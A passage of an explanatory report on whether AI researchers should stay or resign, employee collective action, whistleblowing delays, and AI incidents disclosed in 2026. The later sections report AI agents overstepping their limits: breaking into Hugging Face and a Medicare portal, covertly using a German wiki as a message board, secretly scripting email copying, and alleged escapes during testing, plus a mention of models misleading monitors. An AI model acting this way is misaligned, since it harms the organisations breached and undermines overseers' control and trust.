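Top AI researchers can put pressure on their employers by threatening to leave, because they are scarce and companies can't build better models without them. Pay for the most sought-after has reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Staff also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers, and it has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. A spokesperson said OpenAI bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology.

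A researcher who resigns gives up most of this influence and no longer sees how the next model behaves in tests. Someone less worried may take her job, and the work will continue. Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race. Hubinger's reply shows that at least one senior researcher could criticize his company's progress in public without resigning.

If she and others like her stay, people who understand the danger will be present when the company makes its riskiest decisions, rather than only people who were never worried.

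### The case for leaving

Coxon worked on making models more capable. A researcher in that position adds to the danger every week, whatever she says in meetings. To justify staying, her influence on safety has to outweigh the progress she contributes, and few people can show that theirs does.

Staff at every AI company can also argue that someone worse would take over. If they all accept this argument, nobody slows down. Coxon described Anthropic in these terms in a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish. He wrote that its staff understand the risks but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves. He thought it arrogant for a private company to take such a gamble on everyone's behalf.

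Someone who plans to leave only when things get bad enough may also keep putting it off, as Hirschman's argument about what people give up to join suggests. Adelman recalls in *Listen Closely* that James Mattis served two years as US defense secretary despite profound disagreements with President Trump, then resigned. Staying may have let him prevent some decisions, but it may also have reassured people about others.

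Leaving a job is a sacrifice, so outsiders can take it as a sign that the person means what she says. Leaving can also help those who remain. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants more public pressure on AI companies, argues that the companies fear their staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. If nobody ever resigns, managers have less reason to take that fear seriously.

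### What decides between them

Whether to leave depends partly on the job. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behavior does less to speed up development than someone in pretraining, and her company might replace her with someone less careful or with nobody. The case for staying is stronger for her than it was for Coxon.

The case for staying also depends on whether managers will change a decision when that means giving something up. The examples of influence at OpenAI mostly concern political donations and legislation. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Both accounts could be accurate if staff have more influence over the company's public positions than over its release dates. That would weaken the case for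 staying, because a worried researcher most needs to affect decisions about testing and release.

A researcher who stays can test her own influence. She could write down the safety request that matters most to her and the date by which she expects an answer, then show the note to a colleague who will hold her to it. If her managers have refused or ignored the request by that date, she will have better evidence than before about what staying achieves.

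## Employees of technology companies acting together

A researcher who wants her managers to answer a safety request may show it to a colleague and find that he wants the same thing. They can then make the request together, and dozens of others can join them. Technology employees who act together usually write an open letter or a petition, and occasionally they walk out.

### How numbers change the risk

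Reporting is safer and more useful when many employees do it together. Suppose a company would dismiss three signers of a letter as a warning to the rest. Each signer's chance of being dismissed is 30 percent if ten employees sign and 0.3 percent if 1,000 do. The company could dismiss all 1,000, but it would lose people it needs to run its products. Managers are also more likely to respond to 1,000 people than to one.

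Employees who act together rarely face equal risk. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) point out in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* that individuals often bear the consequences of joint action. Whoever drafts a letter or speaks to the press is the easiest to single out.

Signatures also show employees what their colleagues think. Someone who took her colleagues' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong may change her mind when she sees 200 of their names. In 2026 hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

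The number of signers is weaker evidence for outsiders. If 1,000 people sign after reading the same news story, outsiders learn how many are worried but don't gain 1,000 separate observations of the problem.

### Signing only if others do

Many people would sign a letter only if enough others did, which is called conditional commitment. Suppose ten engineers share a concern. One would sign alone, and each of the other nine would sign only if at least five others did. If an organizer posts a letter for open signature, only one engineer will sign. If she collects signatures privately and promises to publish only once she has six, all ten can sign, because nobody's name will appear with fewer than five others.

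This works only if they trust her to keep the list secret. Union organizers also try safer requests first. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes the labor organizer Jane McAlevey's "structure tests", such as asking everyone to wear a sticker on the same day. If few people in a department take part, the organizers know that the department is not ready for anything riskier.

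Companies can behave in the same way. In December 2016, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build databases that would identify people by religion or national origin, after Donald Trump talked of tracking Muslims. Until then, Twitter had been the only large technology company to publicly oppose a Muslim registry. Facebook, Apple, Google and Microsoft followed, and Boag and colleagues argue that each company that did so made it easier for the next. The Trump administration never built the registry, though it may have had other reasons.

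### What US labor law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees of private US companies who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It would cover two employees who jointly ask their manager for safer shifts.

Whether the act protects a protest depends on its subject as well as the number of people involved. The act protects joint action over employees' own interests at work, such as pay, employment contracts or harassment. It is unlikely to cover a protest against a military contract or an unsafe AI model unless the employees can tie it to their own working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programs without mentioning their labor dispute with it. The act also generally doesn't protect people who refuse one task while continuing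 with the rest of their job.

The act does not protect independent contractors or supervisors (people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct other staff). Courts have also excluded managers who help set company policy. Senior AI researchers who lead teams may therefore be unprotected when they sign a letter alongside the people they manage, even though they may know the most about a danger.

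Even employees covered by the act may be fired and have to challenge the firing afterward. Anway reports in *Tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power* that the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, concluded that Google "arguably violated" the law when it fired three activists. This was an opinion that Google had a case to answer, not a ruling.

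### How often it happens and how often it works

Much of the research uses an archive of news reports kept by Collective Action in Tech, a group of organizers who want workers to build a "counter-power" to the industry. *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action*, by Anonymous and Chau, reports that the archive held 506 actions dating from 1969 to 2022. Because it relies on news reports, the archive misses petitions that managers quietly accepted or ignored. The famous cases are also unrepresentative. The paper matched the actions since 2007 to discussions on the technology forum Hacker News and found that ten of them, all in the United States, had attracted 47 percent of the comments.

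Boag and colleagues classified 150 of the archive's actions on ethical questions. Of these, 73 were letters and petitions and 11 were protest strikes. The researchers did not record how many of the 150 actions succeeded.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found 25 collective actions by employees over AI between 2010 and 2020. They describe three steps in dealing with a harm: someone identifies it, management decides how to handle it, and the company or its staff respond. Employees tend to act together when they disagree with one of these steps and have no other way to influence it. Employees opposed a particular contract in ten of the 25 cases, and the paper lists an open letter in 19.

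*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024), by the same two researchers, did record outcomes for 71 cases in which AI had harmed workers themselves. It reports that employers fixed 26 percent of the harms, and that fixes were more likely where workers had recognized expertise or were hard to replace. Only about five of the cases involved collective action, too few to tell whether it helped.

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) covers 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers, not all of them collective, that US newspapers have reported since the late 1980s. There were 33 anonymous disclosures to the media and 33 quiet internal protests, such as petitions. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, and Abdalla thinks successes have since become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they can't cancel in response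 to pressure from staff. Newspapers may also have become less interested, which would lower the count even if employees protested as much as before.

Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in *Unlikely Organizers* that when technology workers took part in social activism, labor activism became more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They think the social activism builds solidarity among participants and creates conflict with management.

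### Five cases

The best-known cases differ greatly in size and in what the employees wanted.

| Action | Demand | People who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven petition, Google, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract and never build technology for war | 3,000 to 5,000 | Google did not renew the contract |
| Walkout, Google, November 2018 | Change how the company handles sexual harassment | About 20,000 | Google ended forced arbitration for full-time staff |
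| Staff letter, OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate the chief executive and replace the board | More than 700 | Both happened within days |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Protect staff who raise concerns about AI risks | 13 | OpenAI pointed to its existing channels |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government help in building tools to slow AI development | 1,134 at launch | OpenAI endorsed the aim |

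**Project Maven.** Google had agreed to build image-recognition software for military drones, and employees signed a letter opposing the work. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives the number of signers as 3,000, Boag and colleagues give 4,000, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give 5,000, probably because the list kept growing. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018, so at most 6 percent signed.

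Nine Google engineers who refused to build an "air gap" may have mattered as much as the thousands of employees who signed the letter against Project Maven. An air gap physically separates government data from other machines, and Google needed one to compete for secure contracts. Maven was worth only $9 million, but many people saw it as a trial run for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Google withdrew from the bidding for the larger contract in October 2018. It also published principles that ruled out AI weapons, but removed that commitment in February 2025.

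Google employees and contractors walked out for a day after The New York Times reported that the company had paid $90 million to Andy Rubin, an executive whom a colleague had accused of sexual misconduct. Rubin denied the accusation. Belfield credits the protesters with helping to end forced arbitration, which had required staff to settle disputes in private instead of in court. The change did not cover contractors, and Google rejected a demand for an employee representative on its board. Claire Stapleton, one of the organizers, said in MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) that the walkout helped people see the gap between how companies present themselves and how they operate. She and another organizer, Meredith Whittaker, said Google had retaliated against them, and both left in 2019.

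**The OpenAI staff letter.** On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board.

Almost all the employees had signed the letter and had another job to go to, so the board could not dismiss their threat to leave as a bluff. But they were defending the chief executive against the board, whose job was to oversee him. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees who are hard to replace can therefore weaken oversight as well as strengthen it.

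The open letter "A Right to Warn" called for protection from retaliation for sharing concerns about "serious risks", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Six of the 13 signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so signing as a small group evidently gave them little protection. OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline. California's SB 53 later met part of the demand, although the letter was only one influence on it.

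The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was a single sentence, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Everyone who signed it worked at a company building frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number of signatories passed 1,200 the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and Willison (2026) gives 1,324.

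An employee takes little risk in signing what her chief executive has signed, so these signatures are weaker evidence of courage than the 13 in 2024. They still show policymakers that more than a few dissenters want a way to slow AI development. The letter also addresses the problem that each company may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI stated that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. A company gives up much less by endorsing a tool for possible future use than by slowing down now.

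### Scarce skills and their limits

Belfield attributes the early successes of AI researchers largely to their scarcity, which made their threat to leave believable and still gives them influence over their employers. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

This leverage belongs mostly to a few people, since content moderators and workers who label data for AI systems are much easier to replace. Belfield also warned that more people would train in AI, and that a larger community might be less united. Researchers could lose more leverage if AI systems take over more of the research, because companies would need researchers less. Many signers of "Pacing the Frontier" are worried about this kind of automation.

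Boag and colleagues report McAlevey's rule that the more an employer would lose by granting a demand, the more power workers need to win it. In April 2018 only 50 academics threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected weapons project. KAIST soon said that it would not work on autonomous weapons, but it gave up little by saying so. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper criticizing the kind of language models its search business relied on. A letter in her support drew 2,695 signatures, close to Belfield's figure for Maven. Google did not reinstate her, and within three months it had also fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell.

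Companies have also dismissed protesters. Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa in April 2020 after they criticized its warehouse conditions, then settled with them for an undisclosed sum. Google fired 28 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, but that case is harder to classify because the company blamed their handling of information. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI will tolerate only so much dissent, even from people whose skills are scarce.

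### Protest and disclosure

Most joint letters protest policies, and the facts behind them are already public. Google's staff walked out after a newspaper had published the payout. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers of "A Right to Warn" complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from disclosing what they knew, so they could hardly include it in the letter.

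The list of 25 AI actions shows the same pattern. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan recorded whether workers claimed a say because the system harmed them, because they had built it, or because they had privileged knowledge of how it worked. Only eight of the 25 actions relied even partly on privileged knowledge. In some of those eight, such as a letter from researchers opposing a forthcoming paper on predicting criminality from faces, the signers were judging other people's work as experts rather than revealing facts about their own employers.

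A letter is also a poor way to reveal a secret. The organizer would have to show the secret to each person before asking for a signature, and everyone who signed would share the legal risk, including people who had never seen the evidence. A letter works better after one person has disclosed a fact, when hundreds of colleagues can sign it to press the company to respond.

Counting signatures as reports would exaggerate how often AI employees disclose danger. A researcher who has seen an alarming test result and signs "Pacing the Frontier" has told the public that she wants a way to slow down, but she has disclosed nothing about the test and still has to decide whether to report the result.

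## How long insiders know before the public does

A researcher who has seen an alarming test result may tell her manager the same day, and the public may still not hear of it for years. Four separate delays can come between an act and its disclosure:

- **Noticing:** from the act to the first witness.
- **Speaking:** from the first witness to the first internal report.
- **Internal handling:** from the first internal report to the first external report.
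- **Publication:** from the first external report to public disclosure.

Suppose a purchasing manager starts taking bribes in January 2020. A clerk spots a strange payment in June 2021 and tells her director in September. He does nothing, so she goes to the police in March 2022, and a newspaper reports the case that December. The public learned of the bribes 35 months after they began, and the clerk knew for the last 18 of those months: three before she spoke, six while her director did nothing and nine while the police investigated. Better monitoring could have shortened only the 17 months before she noticed the payment.

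Some cases also lack one of these delays. A witness may bypass her managers, or a victim may tell the public before anyone inside the company has noticed the wrongdoing.

### How long frauds last

ACFE records how long each fraud ran before the employer detected it. In its 2026 survey the median was 12 months, down from 18 in 2016 but unchanged since 2022. A third of the frauds came to light within six months, while 22 percent lasted more than two years. The median depends on how the employer found out:

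| How the employer found out | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Notification by law enforcement | 24 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Confession | 14 months |
| Tip, internal audit, management review, document examination or accident | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 6 months |

ACFE concludes that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. Part of the gap may arise because frauds caught early never reach the slower methods. If monitoring catches a theft in its sixth month, no colleague can report it in the twelfth. Tipsters are therefore left with the frauds that monitoring missed, and the police with those that everyone inside missed.

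The culprit's rank affects how long a fraud lasts more than most detection methods do. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners or executives 23. Executives can override controls, and their staff have more to fear from reporting them. Executives also probably commit more of the financial statement frauds, which last a median of 24 months, so rank may not explain the whole gap. Organizations with a formal reporting mechanism found frauds after 11 months, compared with 17 at those without one, though they may also have had better controls of other kinds.

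ACFE's figures for how long frauds last include both the time before an insider notices and the time between noticing and reporting. When a tip ends a 12-month fraud, the tipster may have kept quiet for a year or seen the first false invoice the day before. ACFE can't tell which, because it surveys the investigators and only the tipster would know.

Studies of false accounts at listed companies find longer periods. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 alleged cases that the SEC pursued between 1998 and 2007. The median fraud lasted 24 months and the mean about 31. These durations run from the first false accounts to the last, so they leave out any time between the end of the fraud and its disclosure. Most of the companies were much smaller than those in Dyck and colleagues' sample.

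*Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) found that bets against companies with false accounts rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the problem. If investors with no inside access were suspicious that early, some employees had probably known for longer.

Researchers know much less about how long internal handling takes. The SEC's award files and Brown's Australian data show that most people who go outside try internal routes first, but neither source records for how long. Sherron Watkins waited about two months before she went back to Enron's chairman, and she never reported outside the company. An engineer warned in writing about the Challenger booster six months before the launch.

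The SEC's rules give employees a reason not to wait too long after reporting internally. If an employee goes to the SEC within 120 days of an internal report, the agency treats the information as if it had arrived on the day of that report. An employee who waits longer can lose her place to another tipster. The 120-day limit reflects what regulators thought reasonable and doesn't measure how long people actually take.

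Even after a witness reports wrongdoing outside the organization, the public may not find out for a long time. A False Claims Act complaint, for example, usually stays under seal for about two years.

### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch in February 2014, about 12 years after an engineer had approved the part. The key turned too easily, so a knock or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and stopped the airbags from inflating. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, reconstructed the delay in a 2014 report to GM's board.

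- **2002.** Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it although it fell short of GM's specification.
- **2004–2005.** GM engineers, customers and newspaper reviewers found that the cars could stall. The company's engineers classed this as an inconvenience to customers, and it rejected proposed fixes partly because of their cost.
- **2006.** DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Investigators who later compared old and new cars therefore thought the switches were the same.
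- **2007.** A Wisconsin state trooper concluded that the switch had moved before a fatal crash in which the airbags did not inflate.
- **Spring 2012.** By this time some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags, according to the company's 2015 settlement with US prosecutors.
- **2013.** A lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt, confronted DeGiorgio under oath with evidence that the part had changed.
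- **February 2014.** GM told the regulator and began the recall, which grew to about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Someone at GM knew about the substandard part from the start, and many people knew about the stalls by 2005, but most of them did not see a danger. For about seven years, the longest part of the delay, staff knew that the engine could cut out but failed to connect this with the airbags. A hotline would have done little to help, because they did not think they had anything to report.

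Prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect during the last stretch, from spring 2012 to February 2014, and the company paid $900 million. US carmakers must tell the regulator within five working days of concluding that a car has a safety defect, and GM took nearly two years.

Fear also played a part in the earlier years. Steven Oakley, a quality manager for the Cobalt, told Valukas's investigators that he had been reluctant to push safety issues because he believed the company had forced his predecessor out for doing so. Staff also described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed each hand at somebody else to show that the responsibility was not theirs.

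Valukas blamed neglect and poor communication more than deliberate concealment. GM had hired his firm, which had worked for the company before, so readers may reasonably give that judgment less weight. The dates in his report are more reliable, because many come from emails and engineering records.

### AI incidents in 2026

Several AI companies have disclosed this year that their systems entered or misused other organizations' systems without permission. People at the AI companies often learned of it well after it happened, and the public learned later still.

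OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Hugging Face had already announced a breach on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face.

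In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch et al. (2026) complain that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after the victim did. That is true, but on these dates OpenAI could not have disclosed it first, and the complaint fits two other incidents better.

**The German wiki.** OpenAI agents began posting on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, on 24 May and made their last edits on 1 and 2 July, according to Willison's summary of an outside report. The first person recorded as noticing them was a volunteer moderator, who was cleaning up the pages by 2 June and probably took the agents for spammers. Outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized activity by AI agents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agents Hijacked A German Website Months Before Hugging Face Breach*. They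 gave their paper to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day.

It is unclear how long OpenAI had known. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reports that officials had learned of it weeks before. Nolan wrote in October that the company had reportedly known for months. Activity on the wiki stopped abruptly on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If he is right, someone at the company may have known 74 days before the public did, and almost three weeks before the Hugging Face breach began. But the activity could also have stopped because a test ended on schedule, without anyone looking at what the agents had written.

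*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Some of its investigators reportedly wanted to find out whether the wiki was part of a wider pattern, but colleagues, including members of the legal team, opposed them. The company also calls this account false. If the employees are right, they had noticed and spoken up, and the delay came from how the company handled the matter internally.

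Asking the company directly did not reveal the wiki either. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. No US law required disclosure. The EU's AI Act gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents to its AI Office, and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

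**The Medicare portal.** On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics site belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Emails and messages tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out, show where the time went. In Australian dates:

- OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach.
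- The company emailed the agency that runs the site on 10 September, 29 days later.
- The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September, another 14 days later.

OpenAI found the breach during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It sent its email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. By then the agency's security chief had said he would ask OpenAI to agree that nothing about the breach would be published unless both sides consented. The government was therefore responsible for most of the delay in the last two weeks, while it checked the claim and prepared its announcement. Officials considered the breach low in seriousness, with no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

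Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI had published a framework for reporting such incidents on 16 September, with six examples that did not include Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. There are good reasons to delay public disclosure until the victim has fixed the vulnerability, but they don't justify a delay in telling the victim.

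The table adds three incidents that the companies disclosed themselves. The source for Anthropic's disclosure is Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the source for OpenAI's disclosure about US government websites is AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who brought it out |
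|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breached three organizations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | The company |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | 24 May to 2 July | Weeks or months before the public | 4 September | Outside researchers and journalists |
| OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | The victim's government |
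| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July, suspicious activity | 16 July; OpenAI's role later that month | The victim |
| OpenAI agents used US government websites in unexpected ways | Summer | By 25 September | 25 September | The company |
| OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy emails secretly but never ran them | A few weeks before disclosure | By 18 November | 18 November | The company |

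The companies disclosed three of the six cases, victims two, and outside researchers one. No employee was the first to disclose any of them, although employees told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki. The rule Dyck and colleagues used for frauds would not credit these employees with exposing it. Their accounts still mattered because the researchers could show what the agents had written but not what the company knew.

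All six disclosures came on or after 16 July, although two of the incidents had begun by the end of May. The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to search its old records, and it probably made other companies and outside researchers look harder too. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the breach within days, several of the other delays might have been much longer.

### Incidents missing from the table

The Anthropic, wiki and Medicare incidents each took three to four months to reach the public, much less than the 12-month median for fraud. But a table made in November 2026 can't include a June incident that takes a year to become public. Suppose ten incidents happened in June, and five became public after two months and the other five after 12. The table would include only the first five and give an average delay of two months, when the true average is seven.

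Other evidence suggests that many incidents are missing from the public record. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had made public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI had disclosed 28, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) from Focal News, a local outlet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

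Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in late September. Many of these may be trivial. By early October OpenAI had warned more than 100 outside organizations about its agents' activity. It is also reviewing tests going back to November 2025, so more old incidents may come out.

The missing cases probably also differ from those in the table. Five of the six cases in the table reached other people's systems, where a victim or a stranger could notice. A model that misleads its monitors in an internal test leaves no trace outside the company. If the company does not publish the result, the public will hear of it only if someone who saw the test speaks up.

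## Whether the fraud figures apply to AI companies

Dyck and colleagues credited employees with uncovering 17 percent of the frauds that came out. Because that share leaves out frauds that stayed hidden, it doesn't show how likely any one problem is to come out, or that employees of AI companies will reveal signs of danger.

Suppose two industries each have 100 serious problems. In the first, employees expose 17 and outsiders expose the other 83. In the second, employees expose one and outsiders expose five, so 94 stay hidden. Employees account for about 17 percent of the exposed problems in both.

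The share of known problems that employees exposed can rise while more problems stay hidden. If outsiders can't see into an industry at all and employees expose two of its 100 problems, they have exposed 100 percent of the known ones. For the same reason, the six AI incidents of 2026, most of which outsiders could notice, are little evidence of what staff do when only staff can see the problem.

Employees were the first to expose about 4 percent of frauds at large companies, counting those that stayed hidden. That figure understates their willingness to speak, because an employee who was about to do so is not counted if a short seller exposes the fraud first. If employees would eventually have exposed every fraud that someone else exposed, the figure would be 33 percent, the estimated share of frauds that come to light. So if AI staff behaved like staff at other large companies, they would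 expose roughly 4 to 33 percent of the problems that only insiders can see.

### Fraud and AI danger side by side

AI staff may not behave like staff elsewhere. The table lists nine differences and the likely effect of each on the chance that an employee tells outsiders.

| Feature | Corporate fraud | Danger signal at an AI company | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegality | A crime | Often lawful | Lowers it |
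| Ambiguity | The accounts break a written rule | A test suggests a risk | Lowers it |
| Number who know | Usually several | Perhaps dozens | Raises it, if they decide separately |
| Equity | Often some options | Often very large sums | Lowers it |
| Outside job offers | Few for a known whistleblower | Many for scarce researchers | Raises it |
| Belief in the company's mission | Seldom matters | Strong for many staff | Could go either way |
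| Secrecy for security reasons | No honest reason for it | Real reasons for it | Lowers it |
| Staff who post freely | Rare | Common | Raises it for opinions, hardly for facts |
| Outside evaluators | Auditors with legal duties | Guests of the company | Raises it a little |

Ambiguity is probably a bigger problem than the table suggests. An accountant can check the books against a rule, but the closest thing an AI researcher has is her company's safety framework, a published policy on how it will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even about pausing development, and none reached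 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. A researcher who thinks a release is too dangerous may therefore not find any commitment in the policy that her company has broken. The scores only measure what companies wrote, though, and a company could behave better than its policy requires.

AI companies also have honest reasons for secrecy, unlike companies that hide false accounts. An accountant who reveals false accounts harms only the people responsible, but a researcher who reveals how a model works might help a thief copy it, and a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help someone use it. A researcher may accept these reasons and keep quiet out of conscience. She could still tell a regulator in confidence, so these concerns should discourage leaks to the press more than reports to the government.

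Job offers should make AI researchers more willing than accountants to speak up, and employees in Rusbult's research were more inclined to do so when they had better alternatives. But the best offers come from a handful of rival companies, which may not want a researcher who has revealed her last employer's secrets. Some researchers also depend on a work visa, so losing their job could mean leaving the country.

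Belief in the mission could encourage or discourage reporting. Someone who joined a company to make AI safe is likely to care about the people outside it, and concern for outsiders had the largest effect on reporting in Dungan and colleagues' federal data. But she may also think that her company is more careful than its rivals and that a scandal would give one of them the lead. Someone who finds a forged invoice rarely has this reason to stay silent. My guess is that belief in the mission encourages complaints inside the company and discourages disclosures outside it, but nobody has measured this.

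### What AI insiders say about their channels

There is very little direct evidence on how AI staff see their options. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, and Coventry University are surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. They ask staff whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. The survey's page showed no results in June 2026.

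The survey will probably not produce a reporting rate comparable with those for other industries. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and staff who distrust their company may be the most likely to answer. AIWI also has to verify that anonymous respondents work at these companies, which it does partly by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. AIWI promises on the survey page to collect no metadata, but also states there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Cautious employees who notice this might not take part.

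In the same group's earlier interviews, many current and former staff did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using an official channel would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal, like the snubs and poor assignments described by people who report wrongdoing in other industries. The group has not published how many people it interviewed or how it chose them. It also campaigns for better whistleblowing systems, and insiders who agree to talk to such a group probably have more doubts than their colleagues.

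AI companies have given their staff little information about how they handle whistleblowing. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy by late 2025, and Anthropic was about to publish one. OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a dispute escalated. One AI company, which AIWI's founder would not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

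Outside evaluators could give staff another way to raise concerns, because an employee may tell them things she has not told senior managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a benefit of having outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework. It also says to expect self-censorship, because staff may fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, want to protect their pay, or worry about breaching their confidentiality agreements. A written finding that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could also be used against it in court, which gives the company a reason to want staff to answer cautiously.

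One of their sources found that people may behave dishonestly as a group when they share the reward. A release or a rise in the company's value is a shared reward, so a whole team could keep quiet without anyone threatening them. All of this evidence comes from other industries. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear statement of what employees may say, none of which requires a new law.

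### Dangers that break no law

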